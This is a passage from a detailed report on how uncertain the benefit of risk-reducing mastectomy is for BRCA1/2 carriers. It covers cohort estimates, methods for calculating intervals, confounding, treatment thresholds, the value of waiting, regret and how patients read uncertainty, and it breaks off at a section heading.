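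The studies give similar estimates of the share of cancers that the operation prevents. Willert and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 0.06 (0.01 to 0.25) in Denmark, equivalent to a 94% reduction. In Manchester, Ashu Gandhi and colleagues followed 1,205 carriers for *Survival Outcomes With or Without Risk-Reducing Mastectomy* (2026) and also found a 94% reduction. The Swedish women had one new breast cancer in 5,037 woman-years after surgery.

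Deaths from breast cancer are much rarer in these studies, and the estimates vary widely. *Survival after bilateral risk-reducing mastectomy in healthy BRCA1 and BRCA2 mutation carriers* (Heemskerk-Gerritsen, Jager and colleagues, 2019) reported on the Dutch cohort. Among its BRCA1 carriers, 20 women died of breast cancer under surveillance, a rate of 1.7 per 1,000 woman-years (1.1 to 2.6), and one died after surgery. The hazard ratio was 0.06, but its interval ran from 0.01 to 0.46. BRCA2 carriers had much less to gain, since only 2% of those under surveillance had died of breast cancer by age 65, compared with 7% of BRCA1 carriers.

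In *Risk-reducing mastectomy and breast cancer mortality*, Metcalfe, Huzarski and colleagues (2024) approximated a comparison of the same woman with and without surgery. They paired each of 827 carriers who had the operation with a carrier who had not, matching them on year of birth, gene and country. After an average of 6.3 years, 7 women had died of breast cancer in the group without surgery and 2 in the group with it, a hazard ratio of 0.26 (0.05 to 1.35).

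The newest cohort is the least favourable to surgery. Gandhi and colleagues counted four deaths from breast cancer under surveillance and two after mastectomy, and concluded that women who choose surveillance are unlikely to compromise their survival. But the comparison is imprecise. After accounting for length of follow-up, the death rate after mastectomy was about 0.6 times the rate under surveillance, with an interval from roughly 0.1 to 3, so the data are compatible with surgery cutting the death rate by 90% or tripling it. The low death rate under surveillance, about 7 per 1,000 women over ten years (2 to 19), is more reassuring, because surgery could not prevent more deaths than that.

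Pooling the studies helps less than it seems to. *Survival After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy in Patients With Pathogenic Variants* gives a hazard ratio for breast cancer death of 0.26 (0.05 to 1.35) for mastectomy compared with MRI screening in BRCA1 or BRCA2 carriers. These figures are identical to Metcalfe and colleagues', so the pooled estimate apparently rests on their nine deaths alone. For BRCA1 carriers only, the ratio is 0.13 (0.03 to 0.66). Another pooled analysis, *Risk-Reducing Bilateral Mastectomy and Mortality in Carriers of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variants*, gives 0.14 (0.04 to 0.49), but probably from many of the same women.

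### From two uncertain numbers to one interval

To find the interval for the benefit, a computer draws a value of p0 from a distribution that matches its published interval, draws a value of RR in the same way, and multiplies p0 by 1 − RR. Over ten years, the hazard ratio is close enough to the relative risk to be used as RR. One pair might be 14% and 0.09, which gives a benefit of 12.7 percentage points. The next might be 17% and 0.03, which gives 16.5. After 10,000 draws, the computer sorts the results and discards the lowest 250 and the highest 250, and the range of the remaining results is the 95% interval.

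For cancers, the central estimate is 15.5% × 0.94, or 14.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 11 to 18. Multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together would give a wider range, 9.5 to 18.5.

The table repeats the calculation for deaths and gives all figures per 1,000 women followed for ten years. The baselines come from Wiberg and colleagues for cancers and from Heemskerk-Gerritsen and colleagues for deaths.

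| Outcome | Under surveillance | Hazard ratio | Events prevented by surgery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 155 (126–187) | 0.06 (0.01–0.25) | 146 | 110 to 180 |
| Death from breast cancer, ratio for BRCA1 only | 17 (11–26) | 0.13 (0.03–0.66) | 15 | 6 to 23 |
| Death from breast cancer, ratio for both genes | 17 (11–26) | 0.26 (0.05–1.35) | 13 | 6 more deaths to 21 fewer |

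Surgeons would have to operate on about 7 women like her to prevent one cancer within ten years, and on about 70 to prevent one death from breast cancer. The estimate for deaths is far less certain. The upper limit of the interval is 1.6 times the lower limit for cancers, and nearly four times for deaths even with the more favourable ratio.

With the ratio for both genes, about 1 draw in 18 has more women dying of breast cancer after surgery than without it. It is hard to believe that removing the breasts increases these deaths. Such draws occur because nine deaths are too few to rule this out, and a program given only the published interval has no other basis for excluding them.

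Ten years is also too short to show the whole effect on deaths, since a woman whose cancer appears in the eighth year may die of it in the fifteenth. In the Dutch cohort, the difference in breast cancer deaths among BRCA1 carriers had grown to almost 7 percentage points by the age of 65. *Counselling Framework for Germline BRCA1/2 and PALB2 Carriers Considering Risk-Reducing Mastectomy* summarises computer simulations that suggest a smaller gain, with survival to 85 only 2–3% lower with surveillance than with early mastectomy, provided that the woman also has her ovaries removed. A tool that reported only one of these estimates, even with an interval, would not show how much estimates of the lives saved by the same operation differ.

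The death intervals in the table are probably too narrow, even if the calculation's other assumptions hold, because the baseline and the hazard ratio were drawn separately. The 20 Dutch deaths under surveillance determine the baseline, and they probably also went into the hazard ratio for BRCA1 carriers. If chance raised the number of these deaths, it made both the baseline and the apparent effect of surgery too large. An analyst with the original records could account for this connection by drawing the two inputs together.

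### Ways of calculating an interval

The inputs so far had published intervals, or counts from which an interval can be calculated. Software that predicts p0 from a dozen characteristics has to calculate its own interval, and most does not. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that developers should always calculate this uncertainty, though they do not think doctors should always present it to patients.

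For general use, they recommend the bootstrap, which imitates running the study again. The developers draw people at random from their data, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some people appear in it more than once and others not at all. The developers rebuild the whole model from this sample, including the choice of which characteristics to use, and calculate the patient's risk. After 1,000 or more repetitions, the middle 95% of her predicted risks form the interval, which shows how much her estimate depends on who happened to be in the study.

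One person's estimated risk can be very uncertain when a model is built from few patients. Riley and colleagues used the same method to build two models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 40,830 patients and the other from 500 of them, chosen at random. The model built from 500 patients estimated one person's risk at 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. In simulations with even fewer people, the intervals sometimes covered nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. SSCAR, the model that predicts survival curves for heart patients, was trained on only 156 patients and tested on another 113.

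Accounting for uncertainty can also change the central estimate. In another of Riley and colleagues' examples, a man's risk from a prostate cancer model is 5.1% when the software uses only the fitted equation, but 4.7% when it averages over the whole bootstrap distribution. He had decided to have a biopsy at 5% or more, so he would have one based on the first figure but not the second. The change is smaller for mastectomy. The average of all the draws is about 14.3 points rather than 14.6, because the hazard ratio could be much higher than 0.06 but hardly any lower.

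A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives a new distribution, the posterior, whose middle 95% is called a 95% credible interval. If the prior and the model are right, the true value has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. For a conventional confidence interval, the 95% describes the procedure that produced it, which would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated studies, although most people interpret it as if it were a credible interval.

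A drawback of using a prior is that it strongly affects the estimate when data are scarce. Suppose a doctor expects mastectomy to halve deaths from breast cancer, and is 95% sure that the hazard ratio lies between 0.2 and 1.25. Adding the nine deaths in Metcalfe and colleagues' study changes the estimate from 0.50 to 0.43, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.95. This interval excludes 1, which the study's own interval did not, but three-quarters of the weight comes from the doctor's prior. A screen that shows such an interval should also show the prior.

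Bayesian intervals can also show which groups are underrepresented in the data. Riley and colleagues describe a model that predicted which cancer patients would need urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were less certain for Black patients than for patients from other ethnic groups.

Retraining a large neural network 1,000 times takes too much computation, so developers often use an ensemble. They train perhaps ten networks on the same data from different random starting points and report how much the predictions differ. Wide disagreement suggests that the patient is unlike the people in the training data. Close agreement is less informative, because networks trained on the same records can make the same error. The spread is not a 95% interval unless someone has checked it against observed outcomes.

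Conformal prediction is popular because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, describe how it works on top of any existing model. The developers set aside a calibration set of patients whose outcomes they know, and score how badly the model's prediction fitted each outcome. They then find the cut-off that about 90% of these scores fall below. For a new patient, the program lists every outcome that would score below the cut-off, such as "disease B or disease D". The list will include the right answer in at least 90% of cases, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces longer lists. The guarantee requires that new patients and calibration patients are interchangeable, as they would be if they came in random order from one population.

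This guarantee is almost useless for the woman with the BRCA1 variant because it covers her outcome, which is mostly a matter of chance. If every patient were like her, the prediction "no cancer within ten years" would be wrong about 15% of the time, so a program that had to be right 90% of the time would have to output "cancer or no cancer". The method can't be applied directly to her benefit, because the calibration set would have to contain patients whose true benefit is known, and there are none. Versions for treatment effects exist, but they require further assumptions about the unobserved outcome.

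Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, whereas a real hospital draws one and keeps using it. In their test on images of colon tissue, 19% of calibration sets with only 10 images produced lists that contained the right answer less than 85% of the time.

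With 10 calibration cases and a 90% target, the cut-off is the worst of the 10 scores. If all 10 cases come from the easiest 85% of patients, which has a probability of 0.85^10, or about 20%, the cut-off will be too strict. With 200 images the problem had disappeared. Kladny and colleagues do not dispute the mathematics, and their objection looks easy to meet for images by labelling a few hundred more. It is harder to meet for preventive surgery, because each calibration case takes ten years to complete.

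### What the intervals leave out

All four methods show how the calculated benefit could vary across other samples, or other training runs, from the same source, but they don't test whether the source is right.

Confounding is the most serious problem for the mastectomy figures. In the Swedish cohort, 40.5% of the women who kept their breasts had another illness when they had the genetic test, compared with 16.6% of those who later had surgery. The ASCO Post's *Survival Outcomes With or Without Bilateral Risk-Reducing Mastectomy* reports that in the British cohort, 11.4% of the surveillance group were over 60 at testing, compared with 2.3% of the surgery group. Researchers can adjust for age more easily than for health, habits and access to good care.

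Part of the apparent survival benefit of mastectomy probably comes from differences between the women who choose it and those who don't, because the operation cannot prevent deaths from other diseases such as pancreatic cancer. Among Dutch BRCA1 carriers under surveillance, breast cancer caused 20 of 52 deaths, so preventing all of those deaths and no others would lower total mortality by roughly 38%. After adjustment, women who had surgery had 60% lower mortality. Chance could explain the gap, since the interval runs from 20% to 80%. Chance is a less likely explanation for the pooled estimate of 63% lower mortality, because its whole interval (37% to 78%) is above the one third of deaths that breast cancer caused in the Dutch surveillance group when both genes are counted together.

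The *Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy (CPM) Consensus Statement* (Boughey, Attai and colleagues, 2016) discusses women with cancer in one breast who also have the healthy one removed. In a large American analysis of this surgery, deaths from causes other than cancer fell more than deaths from breast cancer did.

*Survival After Risk-Reducing Mastectomy in Patients With Pathogenic Variants* reports an E-value as a counter-argument. An E-value measures how strong an unrecorded difference between the groups would have to be to explain a result away. For total mortality it is 4.85, which means that some unrecorded factor would have to be nearly five times as common in one group as in the other and raise the risk of death nearly fivefold. If both ratios were only 2.66, that would be enough to bring the interval up to no effect. For comparison, other illnesses were 2.4 times as common among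 the Swedish women who kept their breasts, partly because those women were older. The same paper rates four of its five studies at critical risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence as very low.

The effect on cancers is much less likely to be due to confounding. The same formula, applied to the Danish hazard ratio of 0.06, gives an E-value of about 33. No plausible difference in health or habits is strong enough to explain that result, and the surgery removes the tissue in which breast cancer develops.

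Using data from a different population can move the estimated benefit outside the calculated interval of 11 to 18 percentage points. The ten-year risk for carriers who keep their breasts is about 10% at the rate implied by Willert and colleagues' Danish counts, 15% in Sweden and 21% in Manchester. Multiplied by 0.94, these risks give benefits of about 9, 14 and 20 points, so the Danish and Manchester estimates both fall outside the interval. The figures combine both genes, but that explains little of the difference, because the two genes had similar rates in Sweden. The cohorts also cover different ages and may count different kinds of cancer. For example, the Swedish total of 112 cancers includes 20 that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, as well as cancers that surgeons found by chance when removing breasts as a precaution.

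Risks also change with time. *Age-specific breast and ovarian cancer risks*, a study of 572 Asian families, found that BRCA1 carriers born after 1969 had about three times the breast cancer risk of those born before 1940. Deaths may be falling as scans and drugs improve, but most women in the Dutch cohort had their genetic test before 2010.

Some uncertainty comes from facts about the patient that the software never receives, such as where a variant lies in the BRCA1 gene, which seems to affect the risk. *A Population-Based Analysis of BRCA1/2 Genes and Associated Breast and Ovarian Cancer* estimated a lifetime risk of 59% for Korean carriers overall (44–74%), but 43% for those with a variant in the middle of the gene (22–70%) and 67% for those with one towards the end (41–88%). A program that asks for the position can give a more personal estimate, but the intervals for these groups are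 about 1.6 times as wide as the overall one, because each rests on fewer women. Personalising an estimate therefore reduces the difference between the patient and the average, but makes the average less certain.

An average can also reflect an unusual mix of people. *The Risk of Breast Cancer According to Mutation Type and Position* followed 3,677 BRCA1 carriers, of whom 1,437 had the same founder variant (one that many people inherited from a common ancestor). Any single figure for "BRCA1 carriers" from that group therefore reflects this variant more than any other.

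The rest of the uncertainty comes from the analyst's choices. Treating a hazard ratio as a relative risk hardly matters over ten years, but it does over a lifetime. Multiplying the 72% lifetime risk by 0.94 gives a benefit of almost 68 percentage points, while the correct conversion gives about 65, because a hazard ratio applies only to the women who are still free of cancer at each age. Other choices matter more, such as which studies to pool or whether to assume that the effect of surgery stays constant for decades. Analysts can run the calculation under several reasonable sets of choices and report how much the results differ. For the mastectomy example, that range would be more informative than any of the intervals in the table.

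### Checking predicted benefit against results

Developers can check the calibration of predicted risks directly by counting events in new patients. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. In a new set of patients, women with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of between about 25% and 45%, so the model underestimated their risk.

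No patient's benefit can be observed directly, so developers check predicted benefit in groups. They take a randomised trial that was not used to build the model and group its participants by predicted benefit. Within each group, they subtract the event rate of the treated people from that of the untreated people and compare the difference with the average prediction. Suppose the model predicts a benefit of 10 percentage points for each of 1,000 participants, half of them treated. If 20% of the untreated and 10% of the treated have the event, the prediction was right for the group. It could still have been wrong for every person in the group, because the result would be the same if half of them stood to gain 20 points and the other half nothing.

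The check is also much less precise than the one for risk. With 1,000 participants, the observed benefit of 10 points has an interval of about 5.6 to 14.4 points, whereas a baseline risk of 20% measured in 1,000 untreated people would have an interval of about 17.5% to 22.5%. With 100 participants, the interval for the benefit would extend from below zero to well over 20 points, so almost any prediction would pass the check.

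A model that predicted the trial's average benefit for every participant would be perfectly calibrated in that trial, but it would not help a patient judge whether her own benefit differs from the average. For a model to be useful to her, the groups with high predicted benefit must actually benefit more than the groups with low predicted benefit, by roughly the predicted amount.

Without a trial, developers of a mastectomy tool can make this comparison only between women who chose surgery and women who declined it, so the check is subject to the same confounding it is meant to detect. They can test the baseline half of the formula on women under surveillance, but some of those women leave the group to have surgery. In the Dutch cohort, 42% of the BRCA1 carriers did so. If women with more affected relatives tended to have surgery earlier, those who remained were at lower risk than the original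 group, and an accurate model would appear to overestimate risk.

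## When uncertainty should change or delay an irreversible choice

Removing both breasts would prevent breast cancer within ten years in about 15 of 100 women like the 38-year-old BRCA1 carrier. Whether that benefit justifies surgery depends on how bad she thinks the operation is compared with the cancer, which she cannot learn from a study. Uncertainty about the size of the benefit matters if it could change her choice or if she could learn more before deciding.

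### The treatment threshold

Someone who judges a treatment by its average result should accept it when

p0 × (1 − RR) × B > H

Here B is the value to her of avoiding the event, and H is the harm of the treatment, which falls on everyone who has it. Only the ratio of the two matters. Dividing both sides by B × (1 − RR) gives the treatment threshold, the baseline risk above which she should accept:

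threshold = (H / B) / (1 − RR)

One way to find the ratio is to ask her at most how many women like her should have the operation to prevent one cancer. If she answers ten, she considers the operation a tenth as bad as the cancer. With a relative risk of 0.06, her threshold is 0.10 / 0.94, or 10.6%, and her ten-year risk of 15.5% is above it.

| Most operations she would accept to prevent one cancer | Smallest worthwhile benefit, in percentage points | Threshold for ten-year risk | Position of the estimated benefit (11 to 18 points) |
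|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5.3% | Wholly above |
| 10 | 10 | 10.6% | Wholly above |
| 6 | 16.7 | 17.7% | Crosses |
| 4 | 25 | 26.6% | Wholly below |

Women with the same gene, age and evidence should therefore make different choices. The table covers only ten years, but the operation also prevents cancers after that, so a woman who cares about her lifetime risk would accept it at a lower ten-year risk.

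Medical papers often write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), as in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*. The rule is the same, but B now means the net benefit to people who would have the event, after subtracting the harm of treatment. For the woman who would accept ten operations, B is 0.94 − 0.10, or 0.84, and the formula again gives 10.6%. If a developer forgot the subtraction, the threshold would be 9.6% and the AI would recommend surgery to some women who should decline it.

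Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the threshold "preference" on the graphs that researchers use to compare prediction models. The label is a good one because developers who build a single threshold into a program have chosen this preference for every patient.

### When an interval crosses the threshold

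The uncertainty within the interval affects the choice for only one of the four women in the table. Any benefit between 11 and 18 points is enough for the first two and too little for the fourth. The third, who would accept six operations, should keep her breasts on the central estimate of 14.6 points, but a benefit of 17 or 18 points would be enough for her to choose surgery.

A wide interval can be less of a problem than a narrower one. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, give the example of statins, which doctors sometimes prescribe when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. An interval of 30–95% may be acceptable because every value in it is well above 10%, but an interval of 5–30% may not be, because it includes values on both sides of that threshold.

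The same paper shows how the threshold affects how much data developers need. Its example is a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three facts: loss of feeling in the foot, a missing foot pulse, and a previous ulcer or amputation. Data from 453 people would meet the usual minimum standards for building the model. One rare combination of the three facts carries a risk of 49%, and with 453 people its interval would run from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points would take 9,126 people.

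But the suggested threshold for preventive treatment is about 6%, and someone whose risk is at least 28% should have it anyway, so Riley and colleagues conclude that 453 people still seem sufficient. If side effects raised the threshold to 20%, it would be unclear whether people with an estimated risk of 13% should be treated, and the study would need about 1,224 people. Developers who want to advise on surgery therefore can't decide how much data they need until they have asked patients how bad they consider the surgery to be.

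The same interval can also be enough for one patient to make a decision but not for another. In an earlier paper, Riley and colleagues imagine a man whose estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and in poor health, he might reasonably decline a biopsy whatever his true risk, but if he is 40 and healthy, he might worry that his risk could be as high as 10% and ask for more information.

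All this assumes that the interval covers the important sources of uncertainty. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, built 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the statistical method, how the tumour was measured, the hospital that supplied the data and the random sample of patients. At a decision threshold of 10%, when only the sample varied and each model was trained on 10,000 patients, an average of 1% of models led to a different decision for a given patient than the majority did. When all four varied, the average was 11%, and training on more patients hardly reduced it. The models performed about equally well overall, so a hospital would have had little reason to prefer one to another.

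Mastectomy has the same problem. The woman who would accept ten operations needs a benefit of at least 10 percentage points. The Danish cohort implies a benefit of about 9 points, which is below her threshold, even though the whole interval of 11 to 18 is above it.

### A choice that someone has to make today

Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Decision curve analysis* that anyone forced to choose should take the option with the highest expected utility, however uncertain the estimates are. Expected utility is the average result once all benefits and harms are on one scale. In their example, a statistician has to catch a train and can take one of two buses. One gets to the station on time 70% of the time and the other 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The statistician should still take the first bus, since the only alternative is to pick one without using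 the data.

The same argument applies to surgery. Suppose an operation is equally likely to spare 5 people in 100 or 25 in 100. A patient's chance of being spared is then 15%, the same as if everyone knew the figure was 15 in 100. If she has to decide today and will learn nothing more, uncertainty about the figure is no reason to choose differently.

Vickers and colleagues also show what would happen if doctors waited for statistical significance. In their made-up study of 600 men, at a threshold of 10%, a model for prostate cancer would spare 9 in 100 men an unpleasant biopsy without missing too many dangerous cancers. The interval for its net benefit just includes harm. At a threshold of 7.5%, a study would need about 12,000 men to show a significant benefit. Until someone ran that study, doctors would keep doing biopsies that are, by the best available estimate, a mistake.

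This is convincing for a forced choice, provided that the average accounts for all the doubts. Confounding has probably exaggerated how much mastectomy reduces deaths. The published figures imply about 13 fewer deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women over ten years. If a doctor thinks there is an even chance that confounding explains half of this reduction, the average falls to about 10. A program that showed 13 with a wide interval would leave the patient to make that correction herself.

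The other condition is that the decision can't wait. Vickers and colleagues have in mind a man who comes to a clinic the day after a paper appears and needs a decision about his biopsy. A BRCA1 carrier, by contrast, can have MRI scans this year and decide about surgery next year. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in the second part of their work on sample size, write that if the uncertainty is too wide, a patient should ideally get more information before deciding. Whether that is good advice for the carrier depends on what the information could change and what might happen to her in the meantime.

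### What waiting is worth

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, considered projects that would permanently destroy a natural area. A government that preserves a forest can still cut it down later. If it will learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an additional value, which economists call quasi-option value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that this value exists even for a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk.

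Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule for two periods. Acting now is best only if its advantage over never acting exceeds the value of what the decision-maker will learn by waiting plus the value of still being able to act later, even without learning anything.

Suppose a woman has a genetic variant doctors do not yet understand. Her ten-year risk of breast cancer is equally likely to be 20% or 4%, and a study in two years will show which. An operation would prevent 90% of cancers. She counts a cancer as 100 points of harm and the operation as 10. For simplicity, the example covers only the next ten years and spreads the risk evenly over them. The table shows her gain in points compared with never having the operation.

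| Choice | If her risk is 20% | If her risk is 4% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | +8.0 | −6.4 | +0.8 |
| Wait two years, then operate only if the risk is 20% | +4.4 | 0 | +2.2 |
| Never operate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the choice were now or never, she should have the operation, but since she can wait, she should. If her risk is 20%, she has a 4% chance of cancer during the two years, and operating now would prevent nine-tenths of that, so waiting loses her 3.6 points of benefit. If her risk is lower, waiting spares her an operation she doesn't need. In Traeger's terms, learning is worth 2.2 points. The ability to operate later is worth nothing by itself here, because without new information about her risk, the remaining benefit after two years would be only 8.6 points, less than the harm of the operation.

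Each year of waiting lowers the average gain by 0.9 points, so waiting is better than operating now only if the study's results are less than about three and a half years away. Operating now is also better if the study has less than a 36% chance of giving an answer in two years.

The possibility of learning more also raises the treatment threshold. If she must choose now or never, she should accept the operation if her average risk is above 11.1%. If an answer is due in two years, the threshold rises to 14.2%, which corresponds to a 64% chance that she is in the high-risk group. The example leaves out the value of keeping her breasts for two more years, which would raise the threshold further.

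Where patients can gather more information at some cost, the treatment decision has two thresholds instead of one. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes this result from research on how firms adopt new technology. A firm adopts the technology above the upper threshold, rejects it below the lower one, and collects more information in between. Driffield and Smith (2007), in *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting*, reach a similar rule for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst. Under their rule, doctors discharge patients with very little to gain from treatment, treat those with a lot to gain, and keep testing the rest. Most risk software either has no such middle category or has one called "medium risk", which reflects the size of the risk and not whether a further test could change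 the decision.

The OECD chapter notes that waiting is pointless if nobody will learn anything relevant. A BRCA1 carrier, for example, will not learn from any study whether she is one of the 15 in 100. Damage can also build up during the delay, as with global warming, which makes both acting and waiting partly irreversible.

People flagged by the 2026 electrocardiogram model are in that position. About 7% of them die suddenly each year, so waiting a month for an ultrasound scan carries about a 0.6% risk of sudden death. That wait is clearly worthwhile, because the scan may show that they qualify for a defibrillator based on past trials. Waiting five years for a trial in people like them is much harder to defend, since about 30% would die suddenly in that time at the same rate. But if the device cannot prevent those deaths, implanting it now would only add harm.

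A health system can partly avoid this dilemma by offering the device only within a trial. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* describes such "only in research" decisions as suitable when a treatment has large costs that nobody can recover. But if the treatment works, patients outside the trial lose its health benefits while the trial runs.

Option value can also favour acting. *Cost-effectiveness, pharmaceutical pricing and the value flower* discusses the argument that a treatment which lengthens life gives patients a chance to benefit from later medical advances. For example, a defibrillator that works would keep someone alive until better heart drugs arrive. But for a BRCA1 carrier, the likely advances are better scans and preventive drugs, which would help her more if she still had her breasts.

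Omitting an alternative may do more harm than showing a poor estimate. In *Patient Information and Surgery Decisions*, Cornaglia, Iaria and colleagues (2026) asked people online to imagine being a high-risk patient considering a hip replacement. Everyone could choose surgery or care from a general practitioner, but only some could choose physiotherapy. Excluding physiotherapy accounted for about four-fifths of the estimated welfare loss, and wrong beliefs about the risks of surgery accounted for the rest. When told the actual risks, people who already overestimated the chance of death overestimated it more. These were hypothetical choices about a painful hip, but they suggest that software for preventive surgery should list "decide later" as an option, along with the risk of waiting and when any new information is expected.

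### A worked case: removing the second breast

In *Outcomes of contralateral prophylactic mastectomy in relation to familial history*, Davies, Brewster and colleagues (2016) did a full decision analysis for women with cancer in one breast and no harmful BRCA variant. They simulated 100,000 women for each combination of age, cancer stage, family history and oestrogen-receptor status (whether oestrogen helps the cancer grow). They reported the result in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less.

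For women of 40 with an early, oestrogen-receptor-positive cancer and no family history, removing the healthy breast reduced new cancers over ten years from 46 to 2 per 1,000. It raised the chance of being alive after 20 years by only 0.29 percentage points, because most of the new cancers were early and treatable. These women gained an average of 0.09 QALYs, or about a month of healthy life. Women of 70 with a stage III cancer lost 0.08 QALYs. Women of 40 with an early, receptor-negative cancer and a mother, sister or daughter who had had cancer in both breasts gained the most, at 0.65 QALYs.

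In 10,000 further simulations with varied inputs, surgery had the better outcome every time for a woman of 40 with stage I cancer and no family history. This apparent near certainty depends on how Davies and colleagues valued the harm of surgery. They set quality of life in the first year at 0.70 with the extra operation and 0.90 without it, and assumed no difference after that. The woman of 40 has about 41 more years to live. If numbness, pain or unhappiness with her body lowered her quality of life by just 0.002 in each of those years, on a scale from 0 to 1, her whole gain would disappear. Davies and colleagues cite evidence that quality of life does not differ much after the first year, but they acknowledge that the published values may miss problems with body image.

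Even the first-year harm seems too small. The woman of 70 with a stage III cancer gains almost no extra life in the model, so nearly all of her loss of 0.08 must come from the operation. A full year at 0.70 instead of 0.90 should be a loss of 0.20. The model appears to include only about half of that, perhaps because of how it handles the first year. If it included the full harm, the younger woman's gain of 0.09 would become a tiny loss.

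The assumed risk of a second cancer may also be too high. Davies and colleagues assume about 0.47% a year for women without a family history, or 2.3% over five years, while the typical patient in Sajal and colleagues' more recent data had a risk of 1.06%. Halving the assumed risk would also remove the gain. For this woman, the two choices therefore seem about equally good on average, so her own feelings about them should decide.

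The model also compares surgery now with no surgery. The yearly risk is less than 0.5%, so waiting adds little risk, although a woman who waits and then chooses surgery needs a second operation. A genetic test is often worth waiting for, because a harmful BRCA variant would raise the yearly risk in the model about fourfold, to 1.84%.

### Regret and dislike of unknown odds

Many women choose this operation because they could not forgive themselves if a second cancer appeared. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* uses this kind of anticipated regret to find a person's treatment threshold. A patient can make the mistake of declining a treatment she turns out to need or accepting one she turns out not to need. If she would regret a missed treatment nine times as much as an unnecessary one, her threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

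A woman who declines a preventive mastectomy and gets cancer knows that she might have prevented it, but a woman who has the operation without needing it never finds out. So if a woman predicts her regret accurately, the prediction will favour surgery even when surgery is the worse choice on average.

The same problem affects studies of regret after surgery. In the review that Song and colleagues cite, 95% of women reported no regret about having their breasts removed. This suggests that most women live well with the decision, but it is weak evidence that the decision was right, since those who did not need the operation cannot know it. People may also come to accept a choice because they can't undo it. And the figure covers women who wanted the operation enough to have it, so it may not apply to women who would accept it only because a program recommended it. A fairer study would ask women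 who kept their breasts the same questions over the same years. Regret may be more common when patients can feel how an operation turned out. Cornaglia and colleagues write that it is "not unusual" among high-risk patients deciding about major surgery.

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961, most people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second urn. A patient may likewise prefer a treatment known to help 10 people in 100 to one that helps somewhere between 5 and 15.

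*Rational decision making in medicine* describes expected utility as the only known theory of choice that satisfies all the mathematical axioms of rationality. By that standard, ambiguity aversion is an error that software should help patients overcome. The best defence of ambiguity aversion is that patients have good reason to be suspicious, because published intervals do not allow for confounding, which can exaggerate the benefit. A patient who discounts a poorly supported benefit may be estimating the average benefit better than the software does.

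Caution about the unknown, though, can give opposite advice on the same facts, depending on whether it is applied to total harm or to the benefit of surgery. Suppose the woman with the poorly understood variant has to choose now and wants to avoid the worst case. If she looks at her total harm, the worst case without surgery is a 20% risk of cancer, or 20 points. The worst case with surgery is 12 points, 10 for the operation and 2 for the remaining risk, so she should have it. If she looks at the benefit of surgery instead, the operation could leave her 6.4 points worse off than doing nothing, so she should decline. A program would therefore push a cautious woman towards surgery if it showed an interval only around her risk, and away from surgery if it showed one only around the benefit.

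For this reason, developers should not build a hidden penalty for uncertainty into a recommendation or try to make patients less cautious. The software can show the uncertainty for both choices and correct the factual mistakes behind some fears, such as the belief that removing the second breast adds years to life. It can also tell a patient that she will probably never learn whether the operation was necessary. If she still wants it because she could not bear the worry of keeping the breast, the calculation should count relief from that worry as a benefit to her.

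## How patients understand and react to different ways of showing uncertainty

How an interval affects a patient's choice depends on whether she reads it correctly, and many people don't. Researchers have tested this mainly through online studies that compare people's responses to different versions of the same information. These studies measure understanding, worry, trust and intended choice, and a format can change one of these without changing the others. For example, a warning may put people off a treatment without improving their understanding of the evidence.

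### Relative and absolute figures

For the 38-year-old BRCA1 carrier, the more favourable pooled estimate implies that mastectomy reduces deaths from breast cancer by 87% (interval 34% to 97%). Over ten years, that means about 15 fewer deaths per 1,000 women (6 to 23). A patient who sees only the percentages may well conclude that the benefit is large and that only its exact size is in doubt. In absolute terms, the benefit is small even at the top of the interval, at 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 women.

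In randomised trials, people understood absolute figures better than relative ones and made choices closer to their own values when shown absolute figures (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025, *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*). Numbers also work better than verbal labels such as "a high chance".

An absolute figure can make chance uncertainty clear, because a patient who reads "15 in 100" can see that she may or may not be one of the 15. The figure doesn't show how good the studies were, and she may assume they were good because the result is a number. *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020) describes a focus group on a decision aid for women with BRCA variants and breast cancer, which graded the evidence with ribbons from bronze to platinum. The women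 in the group assumed that any data presented in numbers and graphs must be of sufficient quality.

### Ranges in text and in icon arrays

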